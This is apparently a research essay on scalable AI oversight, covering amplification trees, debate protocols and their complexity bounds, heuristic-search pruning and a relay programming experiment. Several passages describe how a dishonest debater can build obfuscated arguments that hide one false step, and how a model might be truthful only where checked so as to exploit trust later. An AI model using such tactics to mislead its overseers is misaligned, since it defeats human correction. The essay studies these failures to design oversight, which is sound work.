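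His main reply is that the overseer does not have to reconstruct everything and may rely on a method "because it works". If a prover's guesses have been true whenever someone checked them, the overseer can trust the prover on new guesses of the same kind. His example is linear regression, which is much easier to run than a good formula is to design by hand, yet the resulting formula probably contains no information that the person who ran the regression lacks. On this account the overseer has to learn what information the model contains, but does not need to fully understand how it works.

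The track record is not enough when a model's reasoning also implies things that no one can check, or when the model gives true answers to gain trust that it can exploit later. The commenter objected that the hypothesis "this model tells the truth only where I can check it" might fit the record almost as well as plain honesty, and so deserve a probability near one half. Christiano questioned where that number came from. He added that even if the hypothesis were true, a catastrophe would follow only if the model were actively trying to cause one. But the overseer is meant to rule out that possibility.

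Another reply is that the overseer could train alongside the model, share its weights, or look at individual training examples. If the model has come to rely on a set of rules, the overseer can check that they predict the training data well and then adopt them. If the model's concepts are unfamiliar, the overseer must also search for a translation into familiar ones. Christiano hoped this search would be not much harder than the one that produced the model, since the model must already encode part of the translation. He did not consider any of the overseers he suggested plausibly universal without further mechanisms.

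Finally, the overseer can refuse to approve whatever it cannot understand within its budget. Uncertainty is then harmless, because developers can retrain the model to be more transparent until the overseer is satisfied. This is the safest reply, but it sacrifices the most performance. Christiano pointed out that if a model can foresee good results that its overseer cannot, this rule gives the model no reason to use that foresight, and the system falls behind less strict competitors. In a search, the overseer may reject the model's knowledge of which branches to skip. Unless retraining makes that knowledge intelligible, the overseer must either settle for a weaker search or go back to trying the candidates one by one.

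## The view that only the checking needs to be divided

A supervisor who cannot follow how a model found a solution may still be able to check it. One response to the amount of computation that divided search requires is therefore to divide only the checking. A capable model finds the solution by whatever means it has, and the tree of short contexts checks it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, cite AlphaZero as a precedent because no human player could tell it which move to make next, but it is easy to tell who won a finished game. They suggest that problems with checkable solutions are arguably the most important ones for supervision, because these include cases where a model proposes a plan and then argues that it will work.

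### Why an exhaustive search is hard to trust

Besides the computation it takes, trying every candidate can produce many false solutions. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a million. The chain of ten choices has about 10^13 leaves, so a tree that checks them all will accept about ten million false solutions, whether or not a real one exists. If there is one real solution, it will be mixed in with them.

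A search that keeps two candidates at each choice has only 1,024 leaves, and the expected number of false solutions is about 0.001. With the heuristic assumed earlier, it misses the real solution 40 percent of the time, but any solution it returns is almost certainly the real one.

Repeating the checks helps if their errors are independent. Two checks of every leaf in the full tree would leave about ten false solutions, and a third would probably remove those. But every node in HCH is a copy of the same person, so a candidate that passes because that person can't recognize its flaw will pass again when another copy checks it.

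Using a capable finder does not automatically remove this problem. A model that privately generates 10^13 candidates and submits the first one the checker accepts will almost certainly submit a false one. The risk of accepting a false candidate depends on how many candidates the checker tests, wherever they come from. The finder therefore has to be good at recognising solutions itself, rather than searching for anything the checker accepts.

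These numbers hardly matter for a program such as Lean, which makes very few mistakes, but they matter when people judge plans. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that formal work on debate treats human judgments as defining what is correct. Its own guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and both rates have to be estimated for each application.

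### Debate as one path through a tree

Checking is simple when the solution is short. But the argument that a plan will work may be a tree of claims far too large for anyone to read, and visiting every claim would take a tree of nodes just as large. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes contrasted amplification with debate, in which two models each propose an answer and criticise the other's.

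*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method. Two models take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One wins exactly when the other loses. In the paper's example, the models are asked where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or the weather. If both debaters always raise the strongest point available, this one line of argument is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments.

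The saving is easiest to see in a counting problem, which they also use. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. She has to give a count for each half, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob knows that the second number should be 10, so he challenges it. Alice must split that range too, and Bob again picks the half with the error. After six splits, Alice is claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that it is 7 × 13. Doubling the range adds only one split.

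The same idea covers every problem in PSPACE. For a statement such as "for every x there is a y", Bob picks x to try to refute Alice, and Alice picks y. The judge then checks the single assignment that results. In principle, a judge with a short context can do this. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. The theorem still holds, although they suspect that real people would make more mistakes this way.

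The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, had to know which half of Alice's count was wrong, which might mean counting the primes himself. The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. In their own small experiment, two programs tried to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

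### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but gave no clue where it was. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A fast test shows it is not prime, but a dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

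They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts "A" and "A implies F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The debater then splits each assertion in the same way. After 20 rounds there are about a million assertions, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. An opponent who challenges one at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

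A long honest argument looks almost the same to the judge as a long dishonest one, because every step checked in the honest argument is correct and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. An honest expert may find the other side's approach suspicious, but if the suspicion comes from having solved hundreds of similar problems, the expert may have no way to convey it in a debate. Barnes and Christiano note that experts can justifiably be 90 percent sure of many answers without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check.

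They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many errors. In complexity terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish answers only to problems in a class called MA. Roughly, these are problems for which a fast checker can verify a proposed solution with the help of random choices. MA is much smaller than PSPACE, but it includes every search problem with a short, easily checked solution.

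Iterated amplification has the same weakness. According to a reply under the post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split of a question that produces subquestions the model can't answer. The overseer can't always tell a bad split, which leads to a wrong answer, from a good one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

### What later protocols assume

Doubly-efficient debate, a method from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids obfuscation by having the first debater write out the entire argument. The second debater points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays constant even for a very long contract. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

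The method assumes that the debaters can write out the complete argument in steps that people can judge. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why that may be unrealistic. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that take a million steps, each of which would take a person another million steps to justify. The full argument would then have 10^12 steps. Expanding only the disputed step would reduce this to two million, but obfuscation would return because the second debater may not know which of the first million steps to dispute.

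*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's job. The first debater, the prover, still splits the claim. The second, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim, and the prover must then show that one of them is too high or too low. If neither can locate the flaw, the estimator wins. Suppose one of five subclaims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each a one-in-five chance of being false. The prover can pick one and say that this chance is too high, but gains little even if right, because the reward depends on the size of the estimator's error. After another split of the same kind, the error shrinks to one in 25.

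This protocol's main requirements are that the prover can answer every subclaim and that the argument is stable, meaning that slight changes in the subclaims' probabilities cannot change the conclusion much. An honest prover with a correct but unstable argument therefore loses. The guarantee against dishonest provers does not need stability, but it holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's strategy has to be tailored to each prover. The computation also grows by a factor of eight for each additional subclaim in a split, so each split has to be small. A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition of stability after an error was found in the main theorem.

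### How many checks an argument needs

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, measure stability with a number that determines how many checks an argument needs. In their protocol, Alice splits a claim into q subclaims and says which are true. Both sides agree beforehand on the aggregator that combines these answers. Bob can object that the result is too sensitive to errors in the answers. If he does not object, he chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the aggregator, and Alice must defend it in the same way. After d levels, a person judges the one claim that remains.

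Suppose that a claim about statistics counts as true if most of the 99 papers on the subject are sound and support it, and Alice lists 66 that she says meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet them, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which papers are unsound, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she is wrong about it is at least 17 in 66, or slightly more than one in four.

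Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, extends this reasoning to any aggregator. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the result if they were all reversed. Bob gives every subclaim a weight so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest total weight that allows this. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. (With many papers and the same proportions, ρ is 4.) Bob then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the result. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them.

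If Bob picks a false answer, Alice has to defend it at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. His chance of ending at a false claim after d levels is at least 1/ρ^d, so he needs on the order of ρ^d attempts. Checking the entire tree would take q^d checks. With q = 99, ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is about 9.5 billion checks, whereas 1,024 attempts catch a lie at least 63 percent of the time, and about 4,700 do so 99 percent of the time.

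The saving disappears when the margin is thin. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single false one overturns the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so ρ is 50. An argument with a ρ above the agreed limit loses the debate, even if it is correct. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because one should distrust a conclusion that depends so delicately on fuzzy judgments. Obfuscated arguments are subject to the same limit. In the recipe above, each claim needs both of its parts, so ρ and q are both 2. Twenty levels then require about a million checks, enough to cover the whole tree.

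Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for each individual question, and each side's honest strategy is its best one whatever the other side does. An honest Alice must still be able to answer every subclaim. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the number of human judgments to one, but the debaters would have to write out all q^d claims.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two final questions are the same. A checker that asks for m human judgments can raise its chance of telling a true conclusion from a false one by at most m/ρ^d, even if it can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help. This is because some set of final answers would reverse the conclusion, and the checker is unlikely to have looked at any of them. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, being right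 99 percent of the time requires at least 1,004 judgments.

This lower bound treats human judgment as a black box that can be queried but not inspected. Stronger methods exist for tasks with exact mathematical definitions, but using them here would require something like source code for a person's judgment.

The problem also remains without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and they design protocols with a single model. One type works when a small share of wrong human answers cannot change the result, so a checker can verify just a sample of the answers. They cite a proof that no such protocol works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to verify them all.

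They suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This makes each answer more reliable, but a conclusion that requires a hundred separate claims to be true still fails if one of them is false.

### Found solutions and exhausted searches

Li and colleagues do not discuss search problems, so applying their measure to search goes beyond their claims. The application is simple, though, because a node in a search tree combines its answers with "or".

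Suppose Alice says that a solution exists. She only has to name one branch that leads to it, and her answers about the other branches don't matter. That leaves Bob with no choice to make, so ρ is 1, and ρ^d is 1 for a tree of any depth d. The debate follows a single path to a leaf, where someone checks the solution.

If she instead says no solution exists, she must say no for every branch, and a single wrong answer makes the conclusion false. Bob has one chance in q of picking that branch, so ρ equals q and the number of checks is q^d. In the chain of ten choices, confirming a yes requires following one path, while confirming a no takes about 10^13 checks. The table compares this with Li and colleagues' examples for a tree of five levels with 99 branches at each node.

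| What Alice claims at each node | ρ | Checks, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one branch is true, and she names it | 1 | 1 |
| Most are true, and she names 66 | about 4 | 1,000 |
| Most are true, and she names 50 | 50 | 300 million |
| All are true | 99 | 9.5 billion |
| None is true | 99 | 9.5 billion |

The single check in the first row covers a whole solution, which may have many parts, such as the lines of a proof. The work of checking grows with the length of the solution, not with the number of candidates the finder might have tried, so checking a found solution does not take exponential work, however much searching it took to find. Checking a claim that the search was complete still does if the claim can be divided only by candidate and the final answers are human judgments.

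Both conditions matter. Some negative answers have short proofs that don't go through the candidates one at a time. In the SAT example with three variables, two clauses were enough to rule out all four assignments with x true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the guarantees for prover-estimator debate to problems where both yes and no answers have proofs of manageable length. SAT is not known to be such a problem, and most complexity theorists doubt that it is. When a problem has an exact definition, a different kind of protocol lets a fast checker confirm that no solution exists by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power, but the prover may still have to do exponential work.

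Pruning does not make a negative answer much easier to trust, because the only evidence about the branches the finder cut is its heuristic.

### Claims that nothing better exists

The finder's heuristics therefore stay outside the tree. The supervisor doesn't need to know how the finder chose which branches to skip if it returns a valid solution. But if the finder returns nothing, the supervisor must either trust that no solution exists or understand the finder's internal reasoning, which may be as hard as the search itself.

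Many questions that sound positive also depend on a negative claim. People may be able to check from a plan whether it will reduce delays, but to know that it is the best plan, they also have to know that no better one exists. An opponent can help with this, as in the vacation debate. Alice doesn't have to prove that no destination is better than Alaska, because Bob wins if he can name one. If he can't, Alaska is the best place that either of them could find, which is often good enough. The judge still learns nothing about destinations that neither debater thought of.

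A reply under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that any task of the form "find me the best X" produces a weak kind of obfuscated argument, because Alice may give her best answer so far while knowing that more work would find a better one. The reply proposes giving one side more resources and seeing whether the outcome changes. This should work when extra effort gradually produces better answers, as it might with transit plans, but not for a problem like factoring, where a search can produce nothing useful for years and then suddenly succeed.

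Safety questions often contain a negative claim of this second kind. The same post gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him enormous power through a few key phrases that the laws' sponsors did not understand. A judge could have recognised the danger if an equally skilled lawyer had pointed to the right phrase. If the lawyer finds nothing, the judge cannot tell whether the law is safe or the phrase is too well hidden.

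## Where the knowledge that prunes a search could be kept

If a finder's heuristics stay outside the tree, the supervisor must trust them or do without them. The alternative is to keep the pruning knowledge inside the tree, but the views described so far differ on whether that is possible. What a tree would need depends on how much knowledge the pruning takes and how many nodes must use it.

### Short hints and the knowledge behind them

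Suppose a node in the chain of ten choices sorts its 20 candidates into ten pairs, and someone tells it which pair contains the right one. Naming one pair out of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Ten such hints, one for each choice, take about 33 bits, roughly as much as four letters of text, and cut the tree from about 10^13 leaves to 1,024. Even the complete solution takes only about 43 bits. The hints therefore fit into any context that can hold the question.

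Choosing the right hint may take far more knowledge than the hint contains. Ramanujan's hint for the street puzzle could have been "try a continued fraction", which is short enough for any message, but choosing it drew on years of work with continued fractions. That hint helps only with puzzles of that kind, and someone who can give good hints throughout a field must know something about every part of it. The length of one hint doesn't show how much knowledge that takes, because producing all the hints might require only a one-line rule or a table with billions of entries.

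### A tree of identical copies

Every node in an HCH tree is a copy of Hugh with the same memories, so a tree of a thousand nodes can draw on only one career's experience, unlike a hospital with a thousand doctors. After a copy answers its question, everything it learned is lost except what it wrote in its answer.

A node that has to drop 18 of its 20 candidates can therefore use what Hugh already knew, what came with the question, or what it can find out by asking subquestions. An expert Hugh would help, but nobody is an expert in everything a large search might involve. The designers could use different specialists in the tree, but they would have to collect training data from each one, and each node would need a way to choose which specialist to ask.

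Knowledge included in a question must come from the parent node, which is also a copy of Hugh and had to get it from somewhere. If a node asks subquestions instead, answering them adds to the tree's total work. The standard pruning methods in computer science differ in how much knowledge they need from each of these sources.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Programs that play games such as chess use a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a player has found a move that guarantees a score of 5. While examining a second move, the player finds a reply that lets the opponent hold the score to 3. The second move is therefore worse than the first, and the player can skip the opponent's other replies to it. To make such cuts, a node needs only two numbers from its parent, called alpha and beta, which are the best scores that each side can already force.

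The saving depends on the order in which nodes examine the moves. With b moves at each of n turns, the full tree has b^n leaves. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, alpha-beta examines all of them in the worst case, but only b^⌈n/2⌉ + b^⌊n/2⌋ − 1 if it always tries the best move first. Here ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. A game with 20 moves at each of ten turns has about 10^13 leaves, as many as the chain of ten choices. Perfect ordering reduces these to 20^5 + 20^5 − 1, or about 6.4 million.

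Perfect ordering would lead directly to the solution in the chain, but in a game it would still leave millions of leaves, because a player needs an answer to every reply the opponent might make. Most of the knowledge is in the ordering, which alpha and beta don't provide. According to the wiki, much of the effort of writing a good chess program goes into move ordering, and *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* adds that real programs order their moves almost perfectly. To do this, they depend on their programmers' knowledge of chess, stored results from earlier searches, or a trained network. A tree of reasoners would need an equivalent source of knowledge to order its own search.

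Alpha-beta also gives up some parallelism, because a node has no useful score to pass on until it gets a result for one of its moves. With perfect ordering, only the nodes along the best line of play have to wait for the result of their first move before asking about the other 19. If each question takes one round and each answer another, the search takes 130 rounds, compared with 20 for the plain tree. At fifteen minutes a round, that is 32.5 hours instead of five. This delay is small compared with the saving, since alpha-beta removes all but about one leaf in 1.6 million. With poor ordering, however, many more nodes would have to try their moves one at a time.

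### Tables of distances

Other methods store their knowledge in advance. Painting the 8 corner pieces of a Rubik's Cube black makes the puzzle easier, because only the 12 edge pieces have to return to their places. Any solution to the real cube also solves the painted one, so the real cube needs at least as many moves. A program can work backwards from the solved position and record how many moves each arrangement of the edges needs. This record is called a pattern database.

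Suppose the program is looking for a solution of at most 12 moves. After 5 moves, it looks up the current arrangement of the edges in a table and finds that it needs at least 8 more. Any solution on this branch would take at least 13 moves, so the program can safely abandon it. The twelve edges have about 980 billion arrangements, so practical tables cover fewer pieces. In 1997, the computer scientist Richard Korf published the first shortest solutions of random cubes found by a general-purpose search program, which used tables of this kind.

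Korf also conjectured that m × t ≈ n, where m is the number of entries in the table, t is the number of positions the search expands, and n is the number of nodes in the full tree. To expand a position is to list the positions one move away from it. Korf later refined the conjecture by replacing m with M = m/(1 + log m). Holte (2014), in *Korf's Conjecture and the Future of Abstraction-based Heuristics*, checked the refined version against Korf's measurements, which came from searching 1,000 cubes to a depth of 12 moves with four tables.

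| Pieces in the table | Entries (m) | Positions expanded per cube (t) | M × t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 corners | 14.7 million | 20.9 million | 4.17 × 10^13 |
| 6 edges | 42.6 million | 8.1 million | 4.42 × 10^13 |
| 8 corners | 88.2 million | 3.7 million | 4.08 × 10^13 |
| 7 edges | 510.9 million | 0.67 million | 3.92 × 10^13 |

The largest table has 35 times as many entries as the smallest, and using it reduced the number of positions expanded by a factor of 31. When each table's number of entries is multiplied by the number of positions expanded, the largest product is about 13 percent above the smallest.

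With branching factor b, a table covering every position within d moves of the goal has about b^d entries. It saves the search roughly its last d levels, which reduces the work by the same factor. Edelkamp's *Prediction of Regular Search Tree Growth by Spectral Analysis* describes this kind of heuristic as a bonus to the search depth that leaves the branching factor of a deep search unchanged. Ranking 20 candidates and keeping 2 lowers the branching factor, but it can discard the solution, which a table of minimum distances never does.

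Holte concludes that the conjecture, if true, sets a fundamental limit. As a puzzle gets bigger, n grows exponentially, so at least one of the table size and the search time must grow exponentially too. If both grow, each needs to grow only as the square root of n. For the chain of ten choices, a table of about 21 million entries would reduce the number of positions to expand from 10^13 to 3.2 million. For a chain of twenty choices, the number of table entries and the number of positions to expand would both exceed 10^13.

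A node that uses such a table needs only one small number from it, but the table for seven edges has half a billion entries. No node can hold them all, so a tree without pointers cannot store the table.

Some knowledge takes much less room than the conjecture suggests. Holte describes a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with five disks and three pegs, in which a table records only how many disks are on each peg. The table has 21 entries, but the distance in each is the number of disks not yet on the goal peg, so a table with 6 entries gives the same hints. A single sentence that Hugh could remember would do the same.

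Holte's best hope for larger puzzles is to add up estimates for separate parts. If a table covers the moves that any k disks need, a program can split 2k disks into two groups of k, look up each group in the same table and add the results. A similar method for sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping the top of the stack needed only 120 times as many search nodes for 40 pancakes as for 20, although the number of possible stacks rose from about 2 × 10^18 to 8 × 10^47. A tree of short contexts suits this method because separate nodes can estimate the parts and their parent only has to add the estimates. But someone has to discover that the estimates can be added, and Wentworth's doubts about finding good divisions apply here too.

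### Working out the heuristic again

A node without a table could ask other nodes to calculate the entry it needs. For example, a node considering a transit plan might ask how many steps the plan would take with an unlimited budget. If even that version takes too many steps, the real plan does too, and the node can drop it.

Valtorta (1983), in *A Result on the Computational Complexity of Heuristic Estimates*, proved that this can't reduce the total search if the tree finds the answer by blind search. A blind search works outwards from the start, expanding the nearest positions first, with no information about where the goal is. Valtorta considered problems whose simplified version has the same positions but fewer restrictions on moves. A program searches the simplified version blindly to estimate each position's distance from the goal, then uses the estimates to guide its search of the real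 problem. Counting both searches, the program expands every position that a blind search of the real problem would have expanded.

For example, suppose the shortest solution takes 10 moves, and the program has reached a position P in 4. It can safely drop P only if it finds that the goal is at least 6 moves from P. Dropping P saves it from expanding at most the positions less than 6 moves from P, since a blind search of the real problem would go no further. But to find that the goal is at least 6 moves away, the program has to expand every position less than 6 moves from P in the simplified problem. Because the simplified problem has fewer restrictions, its distances are no longer than the real ones, so these positions include all those that dropping P would save.

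Adding further levels of simplification doesn't help. In *A New Result on the Complexity of Heuristic Estimates*, Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta (1992) proved that if a program guides its search of a simplified problem with estimates from an even simpler one, it would do at least as well, apart from ties, to use the simplest estimates directly on the real problem. Simplifying a problem is therefore useful only if the simplified version can be solved efficiently. One way to do this, which they mention, is to split it into independent subproblems, and a tree of reasoners does this well. Asking other nodes for an estimate is therefore worthwhile if the simplified problem splits this way, but not if they have to search for the answer by trying every possibility.

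These theorems assume that every expansion takes the same amount of work, though a step in the simplified problem may take less. Valtorta calls this a "remarkable shortcoming". The theorems also assume that simplifying the problem leaves its positions distinct. In the mid-1990s, Holte, Perez and colleagues showed in *Hierarchical A\** that a program can do better if it merges many positions into one.

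Their example is a square grid with 1,000 points on each side, where the task is to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. A blind search expands about half a million points. If the program ignores height, each column becomes a single position and the grid becomes a line of 1,000. One search along this line gives the exact distance for every point in the grid, and the program follows the bottom row directly to the goal. In total it expands about 2,000 positions.

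For puzzles without such an obvious simplification, the gains were much smaller. Holte and colleagues tested eight search problems with between 720 and 4,493 positions. Their first version expanded more positions than blind search on all eight, and more than 17 times as many on the Towers of Hanoi. It searched the same merged positions again for each new estimate, even though it stored some results. When it stored more of what each search had found, it beat blind search on five of the problems. With coarser merging it beat blind search on all eight, but the savings ranged from 1 to 32 percent, and the extra bookkeeping took up nearly all the time saved.

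Recalculating a heuristic therefore depends on memoization, which basic HCH lacks. With a store of answers, the tree can calculate only the table entries that a given problem requires. Holte, Grajkowski and Tanner (2005) did this in *Hierarchical Heuristic Search Revisited* and solved single problems up to a hundred times faster than they could have built a full table. According to Holte's later account, they calculated about 1 percent of the entries. It is not known whether that share stays so low as problems grow.

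### Learning from failed branches

A failed branch can also provide knowledge that prunes other branches. In the earlier SAT example, the clauses "not x, or z" and "not x, or not z" together ruled out x = true. Suppose these clauses are part of a larger formula, and the tree chooses values for 20 other variables before x. More than a million branches then reach x, and in each of them a node tries x = true and finds the same contradiction. If the first node to find it could tell the others that x is false, they wouldn't need to try x = true.

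Modern SAT solvers keep this knowledge in learned clauses. When a branch fails, the solver works out which choices caused the failure and adds a clause that rules out that combination. It then applies the clause everywhere in the search, including in branches that otherwise have nothing in common with the failed one.

Nodes in weak HCH can do part of this by returning a reason along with "no". Suppose a node splits on a variable w, and the branch with w true fails for a reason that doesn't involve w. The branch with w false must fail for the same reason, so the node can skip it and pass the reason up. But if all the nodes work in parallel, the reason never reaches branches elsewhere in the tree that would fail for the same reason.

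Proof theory gives a way to measure how much this matters. Resolution is a rule that derives the clause "A, or B" from "A, or z" and "B, or not z". Applied to the two clauses above, it gives "not x". If repeated steps produce an empty clause, the formula has no solution, and the list of steps is called a refutation. In a tree-like refutation, each derived clause can be used as a premise only once and must be derived again for any further use. The smallest tree-like refutation of a formula is exactly the same size as the smallest tree that splits on one variable at a time until every branch contradicts a clause.

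Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson (2004), in *Near Optimal Separation of Tree-like and General Resolution*, constructed formulas for which reuse shortens refutations exponentially. A formula of size n has a refutation of length proportional to n if reuse is allowed, but every refutation without reuse has at least 2^(cn/log n) lines, for some positive constant c. If c were 1, a formula of size 1,000 would need about 10^30 lines without reuse. They also proved that the gap can't be much larger than this for any formula.

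Each of these formulas describes a network of facts in which some are given and each of the others follows from two earlier ones. The formula also includes the claim that the last fact is false. A solver that derives the facts in order and keeps them reaches the contradiction quickly. Ben-Sasson and colleagues use networks in which reaching the last fact requires holding about n/log n earlier facts in memory at once, and they show that the size of a tree-like refutation is exponential in that number.

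Each fact is nevertheless short enough for any node to read, because no clause in the short refutations has more than six parts. The branching tree has no way to pass a fact derived in one place to all the other places that need it.

The theorem covers only trees that split on one variable at a time and share nothing between branches, so it doesn't show that HCH needs exponentially many nodes for these formulas. Nodes could simulate a solver with clause learning, as the complexity theorems allow. A parent could also wait for one branch to finish and add the clauses learned there to the question it asks the next. Even a single node might be enough, because the short refutation is only a constant factor longer than the formula, and Hugh might notice the pattern and see that the last fact must follow. The result is best read as a warning about the simplest way to divide a search, in which each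 node tries its candidates and reports only whether they failed.

### Pointers

Strong HCH has a place to store knowledge. A node given a pointer to the table for seven edges can look up an entry by opening an index of 20 lines, following one line to another index, and so on. Finding one entry among half a billion takes seven such steps. No node reads more than a page at a time, so the short-context safeguard still holds, and each lookup adds little work.

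Pointers are harder to use for sharing what nodes learn during a search. A node can store the clauses it has learned and return a pointer to its parent, which can pass the pointer to the next branch. But that branch has to wait for the first to finish. If every node works this way, the branches run one after another, and the tree loses the speed of parallel search. Designers could compromise by running the branches in parallel for a while, collecting what they have learned and starting again.

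Ought describes another possibility, in which pointers refer to agents as well as data. A node can pass such a pointer in a message, and the recipient can send that agent any number of follow-up questions. An agent that had answered a thousand questions about lasers would become the tree's laser specialist, so the nodes would no longer be identical. But this agent would have read far more than fits in one short context. A context limit on its whole history would stop it from becoming a specialist, while a limit on only the latest message would no longer be a safeguard.

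### Shared memory

Knowledge could spread through the tree faster if every node could read from and write to a shared memory at any time. Language-model systems already have something similar. Yang and colleagues list existing methods that cope with limited context by writing information to external storage and retrieving it later. With shared memory, a million branches could run in parallel and still benefit from the first discovery that x must be false.

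Ben-Sasson and colleagues point out that saving every clause a solver could derive may take exponential space, so the store has to discard some. A node with a short context also needs a separate heuristic to find the few entries that matter to its question among perhaps millions.

Errors are a more serious problem. A node in an ordinary tree that wrongly reports no solution makes the search lose only that node's branch, but a node that wrongly writes "x is false" in the shared store makes every other node drop half of its remaining assignments. For SAT, the node can attach the derivation of its entry, and another node can check it before the entry is used. An entry like "this kind of lemma rarely helps" can't be checked this way, and it is the sort of knowledge that mathematicians use most.

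Short contexts were meant partly to protect against inputs that might make a person malfunction. Shared memory also weakens that protection, even if each node still reads only a page at a time. A harmful text that could otherwise spread only through questions and answers can reach every node once one node writes it to the shared store, and a node that malfunctions may write more harmful text. Someone would have to screen the entries and would then be exposed to all of them.

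### A manual written in advance

A third remedy is to spend a long first phase studying the field and writing a manual, which later nodes consult through pointers. This resembles building a pattern database. It is worthwhile if many problems will use the manual, but for a single problem it may take more work than it saves. In that case it would be better to write only the entries the search needs, as Holte, Grajkowski and Tanner did with their tables.

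A manual is safer than shared memory because it doesn't change during the search. Reviewers can examine it once, and its errors stay where they are until someone corrects them. Later nodes keep their short contexts, and a model that imitates them only has to learn to look things up and apply what it finds. But a node has to know what to look for. The manual may have a chapter on Pell's equation, but a node that has reached x² = n(n + 1)/2 won't find it unless the index lists equations by their form.

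How much the manual can contain depends on who writes it. An experienced mathematician could spend years on it. The manual needs to be written only once, so nobody has to train a model to imitate its author, which avoids Yudkowsky's worry about training on examples that take a month each. The author works without a context limit, so the safeguard doesn't apply while the manual is being written, but this matters little if people already trust the author. The larger limitation is that the manual contains only what its author knows and can put into words.

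For a new field, the tree would have to write the manual itself. Early nodes could record small observations, later ones could look for patterns in them, and others could test the patterns on new problems. The tree could then accumulate experience even though no node works for long. This works if the field's important ideas emerge from observations that fit in a few pages, which Yudkowsky doubts. If they don't, a capable model could study the whole field and write the manual. Nodes could then follow the manual's advice without understanding the reasons for it, and the overseer would again have to decide whether to trust knowledge from outside the tree.

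## What experiments with divided search have found

A manual is useful only if a stranger with little time can act on it. In 2018 a group of programmers tried something similar by passing unfinished work from one person to the next every ten minutes.

### Programming in relay

Ben Goldhaber led the experiment with input from the researcher Owain Evans and from Ought, and he and Evans described it in *solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020). The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. The first player received only the problem. Each later player also received a shared document of notes and any code earlier players had written. A relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website can confirm automatically.

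One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are 190,569,291, so a program that lists them all does far more work than necessary. A better program counts the ways for smaller numbers first and builds up to 100, which takes about 5,000 additions. Someone who sees this can write the program in a few lines. Most people would still need longer than one turn, because these problems took a single player 20 to 90 minutes.

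The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in all, or 288 turns, an average of about seven turns and 72 minutes per problem. Some solo players would not have finished in that time either. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced, and noted that they had not made a rigorous comparison.

Players often spent much of a turn finding out what the others had done. One recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read them. The same player made the most progress when the next step was self-contained. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, the program needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could write one in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

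The longest relay had 41 players, who made substantial progress but probably failed because of a bug in one line of code. The website could show that an answer was wrong, but not which line caused the error, and ten minutes was too little time to find a bug in a complex program that other people had written.

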